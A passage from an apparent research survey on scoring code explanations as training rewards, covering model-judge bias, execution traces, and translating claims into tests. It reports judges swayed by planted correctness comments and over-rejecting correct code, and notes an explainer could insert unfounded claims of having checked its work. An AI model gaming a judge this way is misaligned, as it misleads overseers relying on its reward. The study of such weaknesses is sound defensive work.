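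| Change to the code | Incorrect solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 84.7% |
| A comment declaring the code correct | 49.0% | 92.2% |
| A comment implying that an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 84.6% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 44.6% | 87.3% |
| An extra function that is never called | 32.8% | 77.7% |
| A comment implying that a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 79.6% |
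| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5% | 60.5% |

A comment claiming that the solution was correct raised acceptance the most for every model and in every language. The effect was largest for the open models. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 16.5% of the incorrect Python solutions without the comment and 41.9% with it. The expert's comment had a much smaller effect, and for some models it had no consistent effect.

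Comments about the wrong task pushed verdicts the other way. With them, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. These comments affected GPT-4o more than the claim of correctness did, but the claim had a larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Llama models. Averaged over all models and languages, the comments about the wrong task changed accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the beginner's comment, 4.3 for the renamed variables and 3.1 for the unused function.

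Random variable names made most judges more lenient, which is odd if judges rely on names to understand code. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names may look sophisticated to the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the effect began with two-letter names and grew with length. Padding had a similar effect in larger amounts. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of incorrect Python solutions that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53%.

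Asking the judge to write test cases before ruling helped only a little. With Gemini, the average shift fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect Python solutions and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The judge's overall accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from 71.6% to about 67%.

Two of these effects matter for explanations, although Moon and colleagues did not test explanations. First, the comments about the wrong task show that a judge can take a sentence inside the code as evidence of what the code is for. If `top_scores` contained the comment "returns up to k of the highest scores", a judge that relied on it would have one more reason to accept E1. Second, a claim of correctness is easy to add. An explainer in training can't edit the program, but it writes the whole explanation and could say that it had checked the description against the source.

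*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested similar remarks in an audit of judges that choose between two candidates for a coding task. The audit left the candidates unchanged and added a note about each to the judge's prompt. In one condition, the note on the first candidate claimed that 90% of developers preferred its style, while the note on the second reported no preference. The audit tested twelve such cues, including the order of the candidates, a famous model's name and a confident tone. The judges were two small open models from the Qwen family and one GPT-based model.

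The judge's accuracy generally rose when a note favoured the better candidate, and it dropped when the note favoured the worse one. The GPT-based judge's accuracy changed most when it compared candidate unit tests, where a distracting note about matters such as formatting cut it from 77.46% to 62.51%. Guessing would score 50%, so the note removed more than half of the judge's advantage over guessing.

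Zhao and colleagues also found that the general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs, and often kept writing until it ran out of space. Anyone who uses such a judge as a reward has to decide how to score a missing verdict.

### Rejecting code that is correct

Judges also make the opposite mistake, and under some prompts they make it far more often. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks with one correct and one buggy solution each. They gave five models the requirement and the code, and tried three prompts. The first asked for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation. The third asked the judge to explain any rejection and then to fix the code. The table gives the share of correct solutions that each judge rejected on one of the benchmarks, HumanEval:

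| Judge | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every judge rejected more correct code under the longest prompt than under the shortest, though Gemini and Mistral became slightly more lenient when they only had to explain. The increase in rejections conflicts with the common advice to make a model reason before it answers. Asking for a fix may lead a judge to assume the code is wrong.

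The stricter prompts caught more bugs, but even the shortest prompt missed few. Moving from the shortest prompt to the longest cut the number of buggy HumanEval solutions GPT-4o accepted from four to zero, but raised the number of correct solutions it rejected from 43 to 120. For a human reviewer, catching four more bugs does not justify 77 more false alarms, but the tradeoff may be better when the judge's verdict is used as a reward. A judge that rejects most true explanations wastes a lot of training, but the explanations it does reward are likely to be true, as long as it is equally strict with false ones.

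That condition is doubtful. GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval solutions under the shortest prompt, but it accepted 36.9% of the incorrect Python submissions in Moon and colleagues' experiment. Both the prompts and the bugs differed. The HumanEval bugs were planted in short functions from a well-known benchmark, whereas the contest submissions contained errors that the contestants themselves had missed. A judge may well miss errors that the programmer missed. An explainer's unintentional mistakes are probably more like the contestants' errors than the planted bugs.

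Jin and Chen sorted the judges' stated reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48.2% of them, the reason was faulty logic or a missing step, often without a checkable example. Another 14.1% cited a nonexistent requirement, 13.2% cited a nonexistent boundary error, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of these rejections may be more defensible than the labels suggest, because a short requirement leaves cases open, and a judge is marked wrong if it handles them differently from the benchmark's author. The nonexistent boundary errors are more worrying for a function like `top_scores`. A judge prone to them might reject E2 because its boundary is unusual, though accurate, and accept E1 because its boundary is more common in such functions.

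In Crupi and colleagues' data, GPT-4-turbo similarly rejected 47% of the Java functions that the projects' own developers had written, although all of them passed their tests. Crupi and colleagues take this as a sign that judges undervalue human code relative to code from language models. Their figures don't quite establish that, because every human function in the sample was correct and a judge could only err by underrating it, whereas many of the generated functions were wrong and could be overrated.

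Jin and Chen propose a filter to avoid relying on the judge's verdict alone. When the judge rejects a solution and offers a fix, the filter runs both the original and the fixed version against tests, and the results can confirm or overturn the rejection.

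## Can an explanation be checked against a recorded run?

A model judge has to infer what a program does from its text, and many of the judge's mistakes come from that inference. Anyone who can run the program can instead record what it does in an execution trace, which lists the lines executed, the values of variables, the calls and the results. The remaining task is to compare the explanation with the trace.

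### Recording a run

The Python interpreter can notify a monitoring function whenever a program enters a function, reaches a new line or returns. The monitoring function then saves the event and the current values of the variables. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, used a debugging tool of this kind called Snoop. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, write a trace of $T$ steps as

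$$\tau = (l_t, \sigma_t)_{t=1}^{T}$$

where $l_t$ is the statement executed at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the program's state, meaning the values and types of the variables in scope.

`top_scores` makes its choice within a single line, so a line-by-line trace would list the same lines for every `k`. The result doesn't always reveal the choice either, because `k` = 0 also produces an empty list, but by taking the first zero entries of `ys`. Putting the choice on separate lines solves this without changing the behaviour:

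```python
1  def top_scores(xs, k):
2      ys = sorted(xs, reverse=True)
3      if k >= len(ys):
4          return []
5      return ys[:k]
```

Here are the traces of two runs with `xs` = [5, 9, 2]:

| Event | Run with k = 2 | Run with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Call | xs = [5, 9, 2], k = 2 | xs = [5, 9, 2], k = 3 |
| After line 2 | ys = [9, 5, 2] | ys = [9, 5, 2] |
| After line 3 | goes to line 5 | goes to line 4 |
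| Return | [9, 5] | [] |

How much a trace contains depends on the recorder. If line 2 had sorted `xs` in place, the trace would show the caller's list changing, as long as the recorder saved a copy at each step. A new file would not appear among the variables. A recorder that follows calls into other functions would have captured the case-sensitive comparison inside `startsWithAny`, which the model judge mostly missed.

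### Matching a sentence to the trace

A checker can compare an explanation with a trace in five steps:

1. Split the explanation into atomic claims, and split each claim into a condition and a consequence. E1 contains two claims: if there are at least `k` scores, the function returns the `k` highest, highest first; if there are fewer, it returns all of them.
2. Find the point in the program that the claim is about. For both of E1's claims, this is the return.
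3. Read the values needed to decide whether the condition held, here `k` and the length of `xs`.
4. If it held, compare the recorded value or branch with the consequence.
5. Mark the claim as supported if the consequence held every time the condition did, contradicted if it failed at least once, and not exercised if the condition never held.

| Claim | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: with at least k scores, returns the k highest | Supported | Contradicted | Not exercised |
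| E1: with fewer than k, returns all of them | Not exercised | Not exercised | Contradicted |
| E2: sorts highest first | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| E2: if k is less than the number of scores, returns the first k | Supported | Not exercised | Not exercised |
| E2: otherwise returns an empty list | Not exercised | Supported | Supported |

The run with `k` = 2 agrees with E1, but the run with `k` = 3 contradicts it because the program returns early on line 4.

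The "not exercised" mark is necessary because, in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A checker that followed this convention would give E1 full marks on the run with `k` = 2, although half of E1 describes a case that the run never reached.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the checker looks for "the k highest, highest first" in `ys` after line 2 instead of in the returned value. In the run with `k` = 3, `ys` is [9, 5, 2], which are the three highest scores in descending order, so the checker would mark a false claim as supported even though the trace is accurate.

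### Rewards for predicting program states

Researchers already use traces to train models, but mostly by rewarding a model for predicting what a program will do. The model is given the program and an input, answers questions about the run, and receives a reward for each answer that matches the trace.

Tang and colleagues generate two kinds of question. Whenever a variable changes, they ask for its new value and type. When the program reaches an `if` or a loop, or jumps back to an earlier line, they ask which line comes next. The model answers up to ten such questions per program and also predicts the final output. The reward is

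$$R = 2\big((1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{trace}}\big)$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{trace}}$ is the share of trace questions answered correctly. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the two parts count equally and the maximum is 2.

The five-line `top_scores` with `k` = 3 gives two trace questions: what is the value of `ys` after line 2, and which line runs after line 3? A model that answers as if E1 were correct would get `ys` right but the next line and the output wrong, so its reward would be 0.5.

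Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on short Python programs that another model had written. The table shows its average over seven scores from three benchmarks, followed by three of those scores, which come from a benchmark called REval:

| Training | Average | Final output | Variable values | Path through the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
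| Worked examples, then rewards for final answers only | 76.3 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
| Worked examples, then rewards that include trace questions | 80.8 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

Rewarding only final answers greatly improved the model's output predictions but barely improved its description of the execution path. A model can therefore predict what a program returns and still be wrong about how the program gets there. An explainer rewarded only for correct outputs could have the same weakness.

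Tang and colleagues also rewarded the two kinds of trace question separately. The path score was 54.6 when they rewarded only questions about variable values and 74.7 when they rewarded only questions about the next line. With next-line rewards, however, the score for variable values fell from 74.5 to 68.8. Some of these gains are expected because REval's questions resemble the training questions. Still, the results suggest that a reward for explanations should check claims about branches as well as values.

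In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the same problem, which they describe as a right answer reached by wrong logic. They have a language model insert print statements into each program, after important assignments and before each return. They then run the program to get the true values. At each print statement, the model being trained writes out its reasoning and predicts the printed value. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Training also gives more credit to correct predictions that precede other correct predictions.

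Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on CRUXEval and 86.5% on LiveCodeBench, where models predict a program's output from its input or its input from its output. CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model whose training focused on final answers, scored 86.0% and 77.7%. The gap was wider on REval, where the scores were 82.9% and 72.3%.

The stepwise reward used by Wang and colleagues compares only the printed values and ignores the reasoning between them. A model could write that `top_scores` returns an empty list "to save memory", predict `[]` correctly, and get the full reward. Their claim that stepwise rewards effectively rule out reaching a correct answer through flawed reasoning is therefore too strong. This matters for checking explanations because the reasoning passages are the part most like an explanation. Wang and colleagues also put no print statements inside loops, to keep traces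 short, so a claim about what happens in each iteration would have no recorded value to match.

### Reasoning text written from traces

Traces can also supply the facts for training text. Jung and colleagues ran open-source Python programs, recorded the runs with Snoop, and had the model Qwen3-32B rewrite each trace as step-by-step reasoning, producing about 15,000 examples. For comparison, they had the same model write reasoning without a trace, with feedback only on whether its final output was correct.

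OpenAI's o3 then looked for mistakes in the intermediate steps of 200 samples. It found the steps correct in 91.5% of the texts based on traces and 73.0% of those not based on traces. In one of the latter, the writer listed the permutations of "hrf" incorrectly but still reached the right output, so checking only the output would have missed the mistake.

The model judge o3 flagged an error in about one text in twelve, even though the model writing the texts was given the true values. o3's count may also be wrong. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may not always be perfect, but they could not skip it. Training on raw traces cut the average benchmark score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 56.7 to 36.4, while training on the rewritten text raised it to 58.5.

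*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring free text against a run. Its system, MIMIC, starts from programming-contest problems and solutions that passed the contest's tests. It turns each problem into an everyday story and has a language model add print statements to the solution code. These statements may not alter the existing code, so removing the lines they print should leave the original output. A language model then uses the printed values to write a worked solution to the story problem.

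Zhang and colleagues also use those values as a reward. If the reference solution has $K$ steps and a model's answer completes $k$ of them correctly, the reward is $k/K$. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, training Qwen3-8B with this reward gave slightly higher scores on general reasoning (65.2 against 63.8) and mathematics (70.5 against 69.4), and a slightly lower score on code (47.5 against 48.0).

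According to the appendix of *The Imitation Game*, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, compares the answer with the recorded values and decides how many steps the answer completed. The main text nevertheless describes this reward as perfectly accurate and free of any fallible neural network. Comparing an answer with recorded values should be easier than working out what a program does, but the model can still make mistakes, even though the values themselves may be exact.

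The formula also doesn't penalize false statements outside the steps it counts, so an answer that gets five of six steps right earns 0.83 whatever else it claims. A correct answer that takes a different route from the reference may get too little credit because its intermediate values differ.

### Executable checkpoints

A checker can avoid the matching problem if the claim is written as code. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) trains models to insert assertions into programs. An assertion is a true-or-false expression at a particular line, which the computer evaluates every time the run reaches that line.

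Their example is a program that merges overlapping intervals. It should first sort them by start point but sorts them by end point, so it leaves [10, 20] and [1, 100] in that order. The sentence "the intervals should be sorted before merging" doesn't clearly exclude this, because the intervals are sorted by end point. An assertion removes the ambiguity because it has to compare either start points or end points. The one that compares start points fails on this input.

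Le-Anh and colleagues measure an assertion's correctness as

$$\text{Corr} = \frac{\text{tests that reach the assertion and on which it always holds}}{\text{tests that reach the assertion}}$$

and set it to 0 if no test reaches the assertion. They also measure how many faulty versions of the program an assertion rejects, to catch vacuous ones, such as that a list's length is at least 0.

The tested models struggled to write good assertions. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions. Fine-tuning on assertions that had passed both checks raised these scores to 0.81 and 0.68. Each task had at least 48 tests, but averaged over three model sizes, the tests reached only 68.6% of the assertions before fine-tuning and 87.1% after. The available runs could easily leave a similar share of an explanation's claims unchecked.

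Le-Anh and colleagues also tested whether assertions help a model decide if a program is correct. With the 32-billion-parameter model, balanced accuracy was 0.693 from the problem and code alone, 0.727 with prose descriptions of program states, and 0.733 with executable assertions. Accuracy was barely higher with assertions than with prose, but assertions took far fewer tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), 1.36 million compared with 60.91 million.

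When the program contains a planted bug, this training teaches the model to write assertions about what the program should do, so that they fail and expose the bug. If the `>=` in `top_scores` were such a bug, the ideal assertion would express E1. That target is wrong for an explainer, whose assertions should hold on the program as it is.

### From predicting states to scoring explanations

None of these systems scores a free-form explanation of a program. They reward predictions of program states, produce training text, reward solutions to story problems, or teach models to write assertions. Predicting states may help a model explain code, since a model that predicts [9, 5, 2] for `k` = 3 will probably write E1. But a model could predict every state correctly and still write a vague or false description if nothing rewards the description itself.

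Using a trace to reward explanations would require a translator that converts each sentence into a program point, a condition and an expected value. A language model is the obvious choice, but its mistakes would directly affect the reward, so its error rate has to be measured against claims that people have matched by hand. The translator should not have access to the trace, because it could then select whichever reading of "top scores" fits the recorded result, and E3 would pass every time.

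The system also needs inputs that exercise each claim. For E1, that means one run with `k` equal to the number of scores and another with `k` above it. (Turning each sentence into a test of its own is a related approach, with its own difficulties.)

Finally, the reward needs a rule for combining the marks. Le-Anh and colleagues' formula sensibly ignores runs that don't reach a claim and gives no credit to a claim that no run reaches. But averaging over runs gives false claims too much credit. If "reach" means that the claim's condition held, E1's first claim holds for `k` = 0, 1 and 2 and fails for `k` = 3, so it would score 0.75. When selecting training data, Le-Anh and colleagues avoid this by accepting only assertions with a correctness of 1. A reward for explanations should likewise reject a claim on a single contradiction.

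### What a trace leaves open

A trace covers one input. Of the 1,048,576 possible programs counted earlier, a single run leaves 16⁴ = 65,536.

This is a particular problem if the explainer writes from the trace. Given the run with `k` = 2, it might write "Removes the lowest score and returns the rest, highest first." The trace supports every part of that sentence, since the function returned [9, 5] and left out 2. But the sentence is false for every other run in the table (`k` = 0, 1, 3 and 4). Jung and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also generate texts tied to one input, which suits their purpose of showing how to reach one answer. An explanation of a whole program should be scored on runs the explainer hasn't seen.

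A single run can disprove a claim that a program always or never does something, but it can't prove one. It can, however, prove a claim that something is possible. The run with `k` = 3 proves that `top_scores` can return an empty list for a non-empty input, and no number of other runs could show that it can't.

Claims about purpose can't be checked against a trace, because no recorded value corresponds to them. Suppose an explanation states that the function returns an empty list for `k` = 3 so that a leaderboard stays hidden until more people enter. The trace can confirm that the list is empty, but evidence for the reason would have to come from the programmer or the project's documents.

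Claims about running time are also hard to check against a recorded run. A recorder can time one run, although recording slows the program down, but a claim that sorting time grows slightly faster than the length of the list describes how time changes across many lengths. A line-by-line trace of `top_scores` doesn't contain the steps of the sort either, because the whole call to `sorted` is a single event on line 2.

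## Can the sentences be turned into tests?

A checker can turn an explanation into tests instead of matching each sentence to recorded trace values after the run. It splits the explanation into atomic claims, translates each claim into code that passes or fails, runs that code against the program, and combines the results into a score.

A claim can become a unit test, which runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected value. It can also become an assertion, which should hold on every input tested, or a formal contract in a language such as Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that the contract holds for all inputs.

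### Three claims from one sentence

E1 is the false explanation of `top_scores`: "Returns the k highest scores, highest first, or all of them if there are fewer than k." It splits into three claims, and each has a short translation into Python, where `out` is the list that the function returned:

```python
# Claim 1: highest first
assert all(a >= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))

# Claim 2: the k highest, if there are at least k
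if len(xs) >= k:
    assert sorted(out, reverse=True) == sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]

# Claim 3: all of them, if there are fewer than k
if len(xs) < k:
    assert sorted(out) == sorted(xs)
```

The second and third assertions sort both lists before comparing them, so a wrong order can only fail the first. These are the results for `xs` = [5, 9, 2], with each claim run separately:

| Claim | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
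|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highest first | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2: the k highest, if at least k | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not reached |
| 3: all of them, if fewer | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Fail |

Claims 2 and 3 are false, and one input can refute each. Claim 1 is true, but only the run with `k` = 2 tests it, because a list with fewer than two scores is always in order.

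The score depends on how the checker splits the sentence. With the order as a separate claim, E1 gets one claim out of three right. The two-claim split used for the traces attached the order to the first claim, and then E1 gets none right. A reward equal to the share of true claims would therefore be 0.33 or 0 for the same sentence. (An explainer could also raise that share by padding its text with easy claims.)

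The translation matters just as much. If the translator wrote `len(xs) > k` in claim 2 instead of `len(xs) >= k`, the claim would pass on all five inputs, and no assertion would test `k` = 3. Claim 3 would still expose E1 at `k` = 4, but only if the checker tried that value.

### From null comments to free text

An early version of this pipeline, *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012), checked only statements about null, the value that stands for "no object", in comments on Java methods. It searched descriptions of a method's parameters for the word "null". If a word such as "not" or "never" appeared within three words of it, the tool inferred that passing null should cause an error. Otherwise it inferred that the method should run normally. A random test generator then called the method with null and reported any behaviour that broke the inferred rule.

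The tool inferred 2,479 rules in seven projects, with 97% to 100% accuracy, and found 29 methods whose comments did not match their code. Developers had fixed five of these by the time of publication, one by changing the code and four by changing the comment.

Crude word-matching worked so well because programmers write about null in a few stock phrases. But even "must not be null" can mean either that the method will raise an error if it is passed null, or that the caller must never pass null and the method may do anything if the caller does. Tan and colleagues chose the first reading because the developers of these libraries seemed to intend it.

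A later tool, JDoctor, extended the approach to other conditions on a method's inputs and results. Kiecker and colleagues note that it still handles only the parts of a comment tagged as parameters, return values or exceptions. Splitting free prose into atomic claims comes from work on fact-checking model-written text. FActScore, a 2023 measure, splits a text into short facts and calculates the share that a reference source supports. With code, running the program can replace the reference source.

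### Tests checked against a second program

Language models can translate almost any sentence, so they have removed the need for stock phrases. They also mistranslate. When a test fails, either the description is wrong or the test is. CASCADE, the tool that Kiecker and colleagues built, tries to tell these apart with a second program:

1. A language model lists the testable behaviours in a method's documentation, usually in the form "if [condition] then [behaviour]".
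2. The model writes a test for each behaviour. It sees the rest of the class for context. If the tests don't compile, it gets three attempts to repair them, after which CASCADE gives up and raises no alarm.
3. CASCADE runs the tests on the real method. If they all pass, it raises no alarm.
4. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the same documentation, without seeing the body of the original.
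5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version and compares the two sets of results.

| Real method | New method | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No evidence of a problem |
| Fail | Fail | The test is probably wrong |
| Fail | Pass | The documentation and the code disagree |
| Pass | Fail | The new method is probably wrong |

CASCADE raises an alarm only if at least one test fails on the real method and passes on the new one, and no test does the reverse.

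The documentation of `startsWithAny`, the Apache method from the judge experiments, wrongly stated that the method ignores case. A test based on that statement checks that the method returns "true" for the text "HELLO World!" and the prefix "hell". The test fails on the real method, which returns "false", but passes on a new method that follows the documentation, so CASCADE raises an alarm.

Kiecker and colleagues also give an example of a bad test. Suppose the model misreads the documentation as requiring the text to begin with all of the given strings. Its test might then expect "false" for "Hello world!" with the strings "h", "he" and "world". According to the paper, this test fails on both versions, so CASCADE ignores it, but that overlooks the capital H. The real method is case-sensitive, so it returns "false" and passes the test, while the new method ignores case, so it returns "true"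 and fails. CASCADE would then treat the new method as faulty and cancel a correct alarm.

On the 71 false descriptions and their 71 corrections, CASCADE raised 17 alarms, and 15 were right. Its precision was .88 and its specificity .97, but its recall was only .21. The table shows what each safeguard contributed:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False descriptions caught | True descriptions flagged | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
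|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the real method | 41 | 27 | .60 | .59 | .63 |
| A failing test also passes on the new method | 17 | 3 | .85 | .24 | .96 |
| And no test does the reverse | 15 | 2 | .88 | .21 | .97 |

(These counts add up to 70 false and 72 true descriptions rather than 71 of each, a slip too small to affect the comparison.)

Adding the second program removed 24 false alarms but also 24 correct ones. CASCADE generated about eight tests per method, and on average two of them failed on both versions. Most of those were probably mistranslations, but some may have been good tests of a detail that the new method also got wrong.

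When only one description in ten was false, precision fell to .39, so about three alarms in five were mistaken. Results on live projects were similar. Across nine projects in Java, C# and Rust, CASCADE checked 7,756 methods and raised 74 alarms, of which 30 were right. Seventeen of those were minor. Kiecker and colleagues reported the other 13 to the maintainers, and 10 have since been fixed. Most of this work used gpt-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

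One of the 13 was in Bogus, a C# library that generates test data. Its documentation promised a random whole number between any two limits, but the method crashed when the lower limit was close to the largest possible value. The description matched the intended behaviour, and the code was at fault. A tester would want to know about the mismatch, and so would someone scoring explanations, because the description still did not say what the program did.

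### CASCADE as a reward

CASCADE is designed to avoid bothering developers with false alarms. Missed errors matter more in a reward, because training reinforces every false explanation that passes. If half of all descriptions were false, about 45% of those that CASCADE let through would be false. If one in ten were false, about 8% would be. A small model used as a judge did about as well on the same dataset.

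The average difference in reward between true and false descriptions is more encouraging. With CASCADE's verdict as the reward, true descriptions would get .97 on average and false ones .79, a gap of 18 points, compared with 9 to 12 for the judges. If any failed test were enough to reject a description, the gap would widen to 22 points, but more than a third of the true descriptions would get no reward.

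Most misses happened because the tests didn't compile or because none of them exercised the behaviour that the documentation got wrong. Better models should reduce both problems. A trainer could also treat a description with no working tests as unchecked, instead of giving it full marks as CASCADE's rule would.

Gaps in a description can also cause false alarms. Kiecker and colleagues traced the two remaining false alarms to cases where the documentation left something open and the model made the same wrong guess in both the test and the new method. This could easily happen with E4, which is true but covers only the case where `k` is less than the number of scores. A model asked to test and implement a function called `top_scores` would probably assume that it returns every score when `k` = 3. The test would then fail on the real function and pass on the new one, so CASCADE would raise an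 alarm about a true explanation.

The same mechanism led to one of the 13 reported cases. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function that sets a value returns the difference between the new value and the old one. The documentation didn't mention this, and the generated tests expected the function to return the new value. The omission was worth reporting to the maintainers. But a reward that treats such alarms as proof of a misstatement would penalize an explainer for an omission, and the size of the penalty would depend on what the tester assumed.

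### Postconditions inside the program

A checker can use a project's existing tests instead of inventing inputs. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) translates documentation into postconditions, which are conditions that should hold when a method returns. Its tool renames the original method and puts a wrapper in its place. The wrapper saves any earlier values that the condition refers to, calls the original method, and raises an error if the condition is false. The tool then runs the project's tests and classifies each postcondition as matched, mismatched or non-executable, so a translation that doesn't run isn't counted as agreement.

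On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the postconditions revealed 80 of 726 bugs, or about one in nine. For 95% of these 80, the error report from the original failing test didn't mention the method that the postcondition checked. The postconditions can therefore help locate the bugs they reveal.

A failed postcondition is much less reliable as evidence against a description. Zhang and colleagues also ran the postconditions on the repaired versions of the code. Of those written by their own 7-billion-parameter model, 72.3% compiled, and 43.0% compiled and held in every test. So about 40% of the postconditions that compiled failed on code that developers had already fixed. GPT-4o's result was similar, with 44.0% holding in every test. Some of the documentation may have been wrong, but these projects are well maintained, so mistranslation is the more likely cause in most cases.

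A translation can require more than the original sentence claims. In one example from the paper, the documentation says that a method "returns a (possibly empty) collection of legend items", but the generated postcondition requires the returned items to equal the items that the object held before the call. If the method built a new collection, the postcondition would fail even though the sentence was true.

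### When the sentence is false

The usual measures of a generated assertion don't detect mistranslation, because they compare the assertion with code rather than with the sentence it translates. Lahiri (2024) describes two that Endres and colleagues introduced: whether the assertion holds on a reference program, and whether it rejects buggy variants of that program. Suppose a translator turns E1 into an assertion that `top_scores` returns an empty list when `k` is 3 or more. That assertion is true of the program and rejects many altered versions, so it does well on both measures. E1 then passes the check because the translator corrected its error.

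There is evidence that models do make this kind of correction. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, tested how well models turn English sentences about Java classes into executable assertions ("autoformalization"). They had 541 tasks, each with a correct assertion for comparison. The table shows how often a model's first answer was equivalent to the correct one:

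| Sentences | Tasks | GPT-oss | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, written by a model | 416 | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| True, written by a person | 39 | 74.4% | 64.1% |
| About code with a planted bug | 20 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Deliberately false or misleading | 66 | 54.5% | 16.7% |

Both models translated false sentences far less accurately than true ones. Liu and colleagues think this shows that models favor assertions that look valid. The false sentences came from only six of the classes, so harder material may explain part of the drop. Stronger models did better on true sentences. On a sample of 96, GPT-5.5 got 88.5% right on its first answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 90.6%. But the researchers didn't test those two models on false sentences, and a reward for faithful explanations depends on detecting those.

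Their tool, Monty, is meant to pick out the good translations. It prompts a model for five candidate assertions, discards any that don't compile, and runs the rest on generated inputs to check which hold. A model also describes each candidate in English, and another call compares the description with the original sentence, clause by clause, and scores how well they agree. Monty averages eight such scores and drops candidates below 0.6.

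According to one of their example sentences, an element added to a list at a valid index will be found at that index afterwards. A candidate assertion required the index to be less than the size of the list. This leaves out insertion at the end, which is also valid. The candidate's English description included the words "less than the list size", and the comparison revealed the missing case.

With Qwen2.5-Coder and the 416 true sentences, 91.6% of the assertions that Monty returned were correct, compared with 75.0% of the model's first answers. Monty's percentage was higher partly because it returned nothing when no candidate scored well enough. On false sentences, Monty did worse than the same model's first answers, returning the right assertion in 7.6% of tasks compared with 16.7%.

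Monty's way of handling ambiguity would also suit a reward. Because the sentence may be false, Monty keeps both the best candidate that holds on the program and the best one that fails. It then finds an input on which the two differ, and the user chooses which result the sentence was meant to imply. Nobody can make that choice during training, but a checker could instead reject a claim if any reasonable reading of it fails. This would give the explainer a reason to write unambiguous sentences.

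That rule needs a reliable way to decide which readings are reasonable, and Monty's agreement score is a weak one. Among all candidates from GPT-oss, a correct one outscored an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a model directly whether the sentence and the assertion matched gave 62%.

### Restating the formal text blind

Back-translation works better when the comparison stays separate from the formal text. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from the same worry about formal verification. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, but the contract only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this contract, and a verifier will prove that it does.

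The tool makes two model calls. In the first, a model restates the contract in plain English without seeing the requirement. In the second, a judge compares the restatement with the requirement without seeing the contract. Keeping the requirement out of the first call matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward describing the contract as one about sorting.

For example, one requirement is for a method that removes the front element of an array. The contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which has the right general shape. The English restatement of the contract is "all elements except the last one", so the judge compares two English sentences that plainly disagree.

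This fits explanations well because the tool doesn't use the program. It only checks whether two texts make the same claim, so a false sentence should be no harder to check than a true one. If a translator silently corrected E1, the restatement would mention an empty list while E1 mentions all the scores, and the checker could reject the translation.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts were Dafny contracts or theorem statements in three proof languages (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). Researchers usually make mismatched pairs by damaging matched ones, so a judge can score well by noticing which texts look edited, even without understanding them. To prevent this, the benchmark includes 1,029 control rewrites that change the formal text but keep its meaning, such as merging two guarantees into one line or adding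 a double negation. These pairs are still labeled "matched". A prover confirmed each Dafny and Lean control rewrite. For Isabelle and Rocq, a general logical argument covers each type of rewrite.

Each score below is the average of the percentage of matched pairs that the method accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it rejected, so guessing would score about 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the restatements, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

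| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same call with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind restatement, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind restatement only | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

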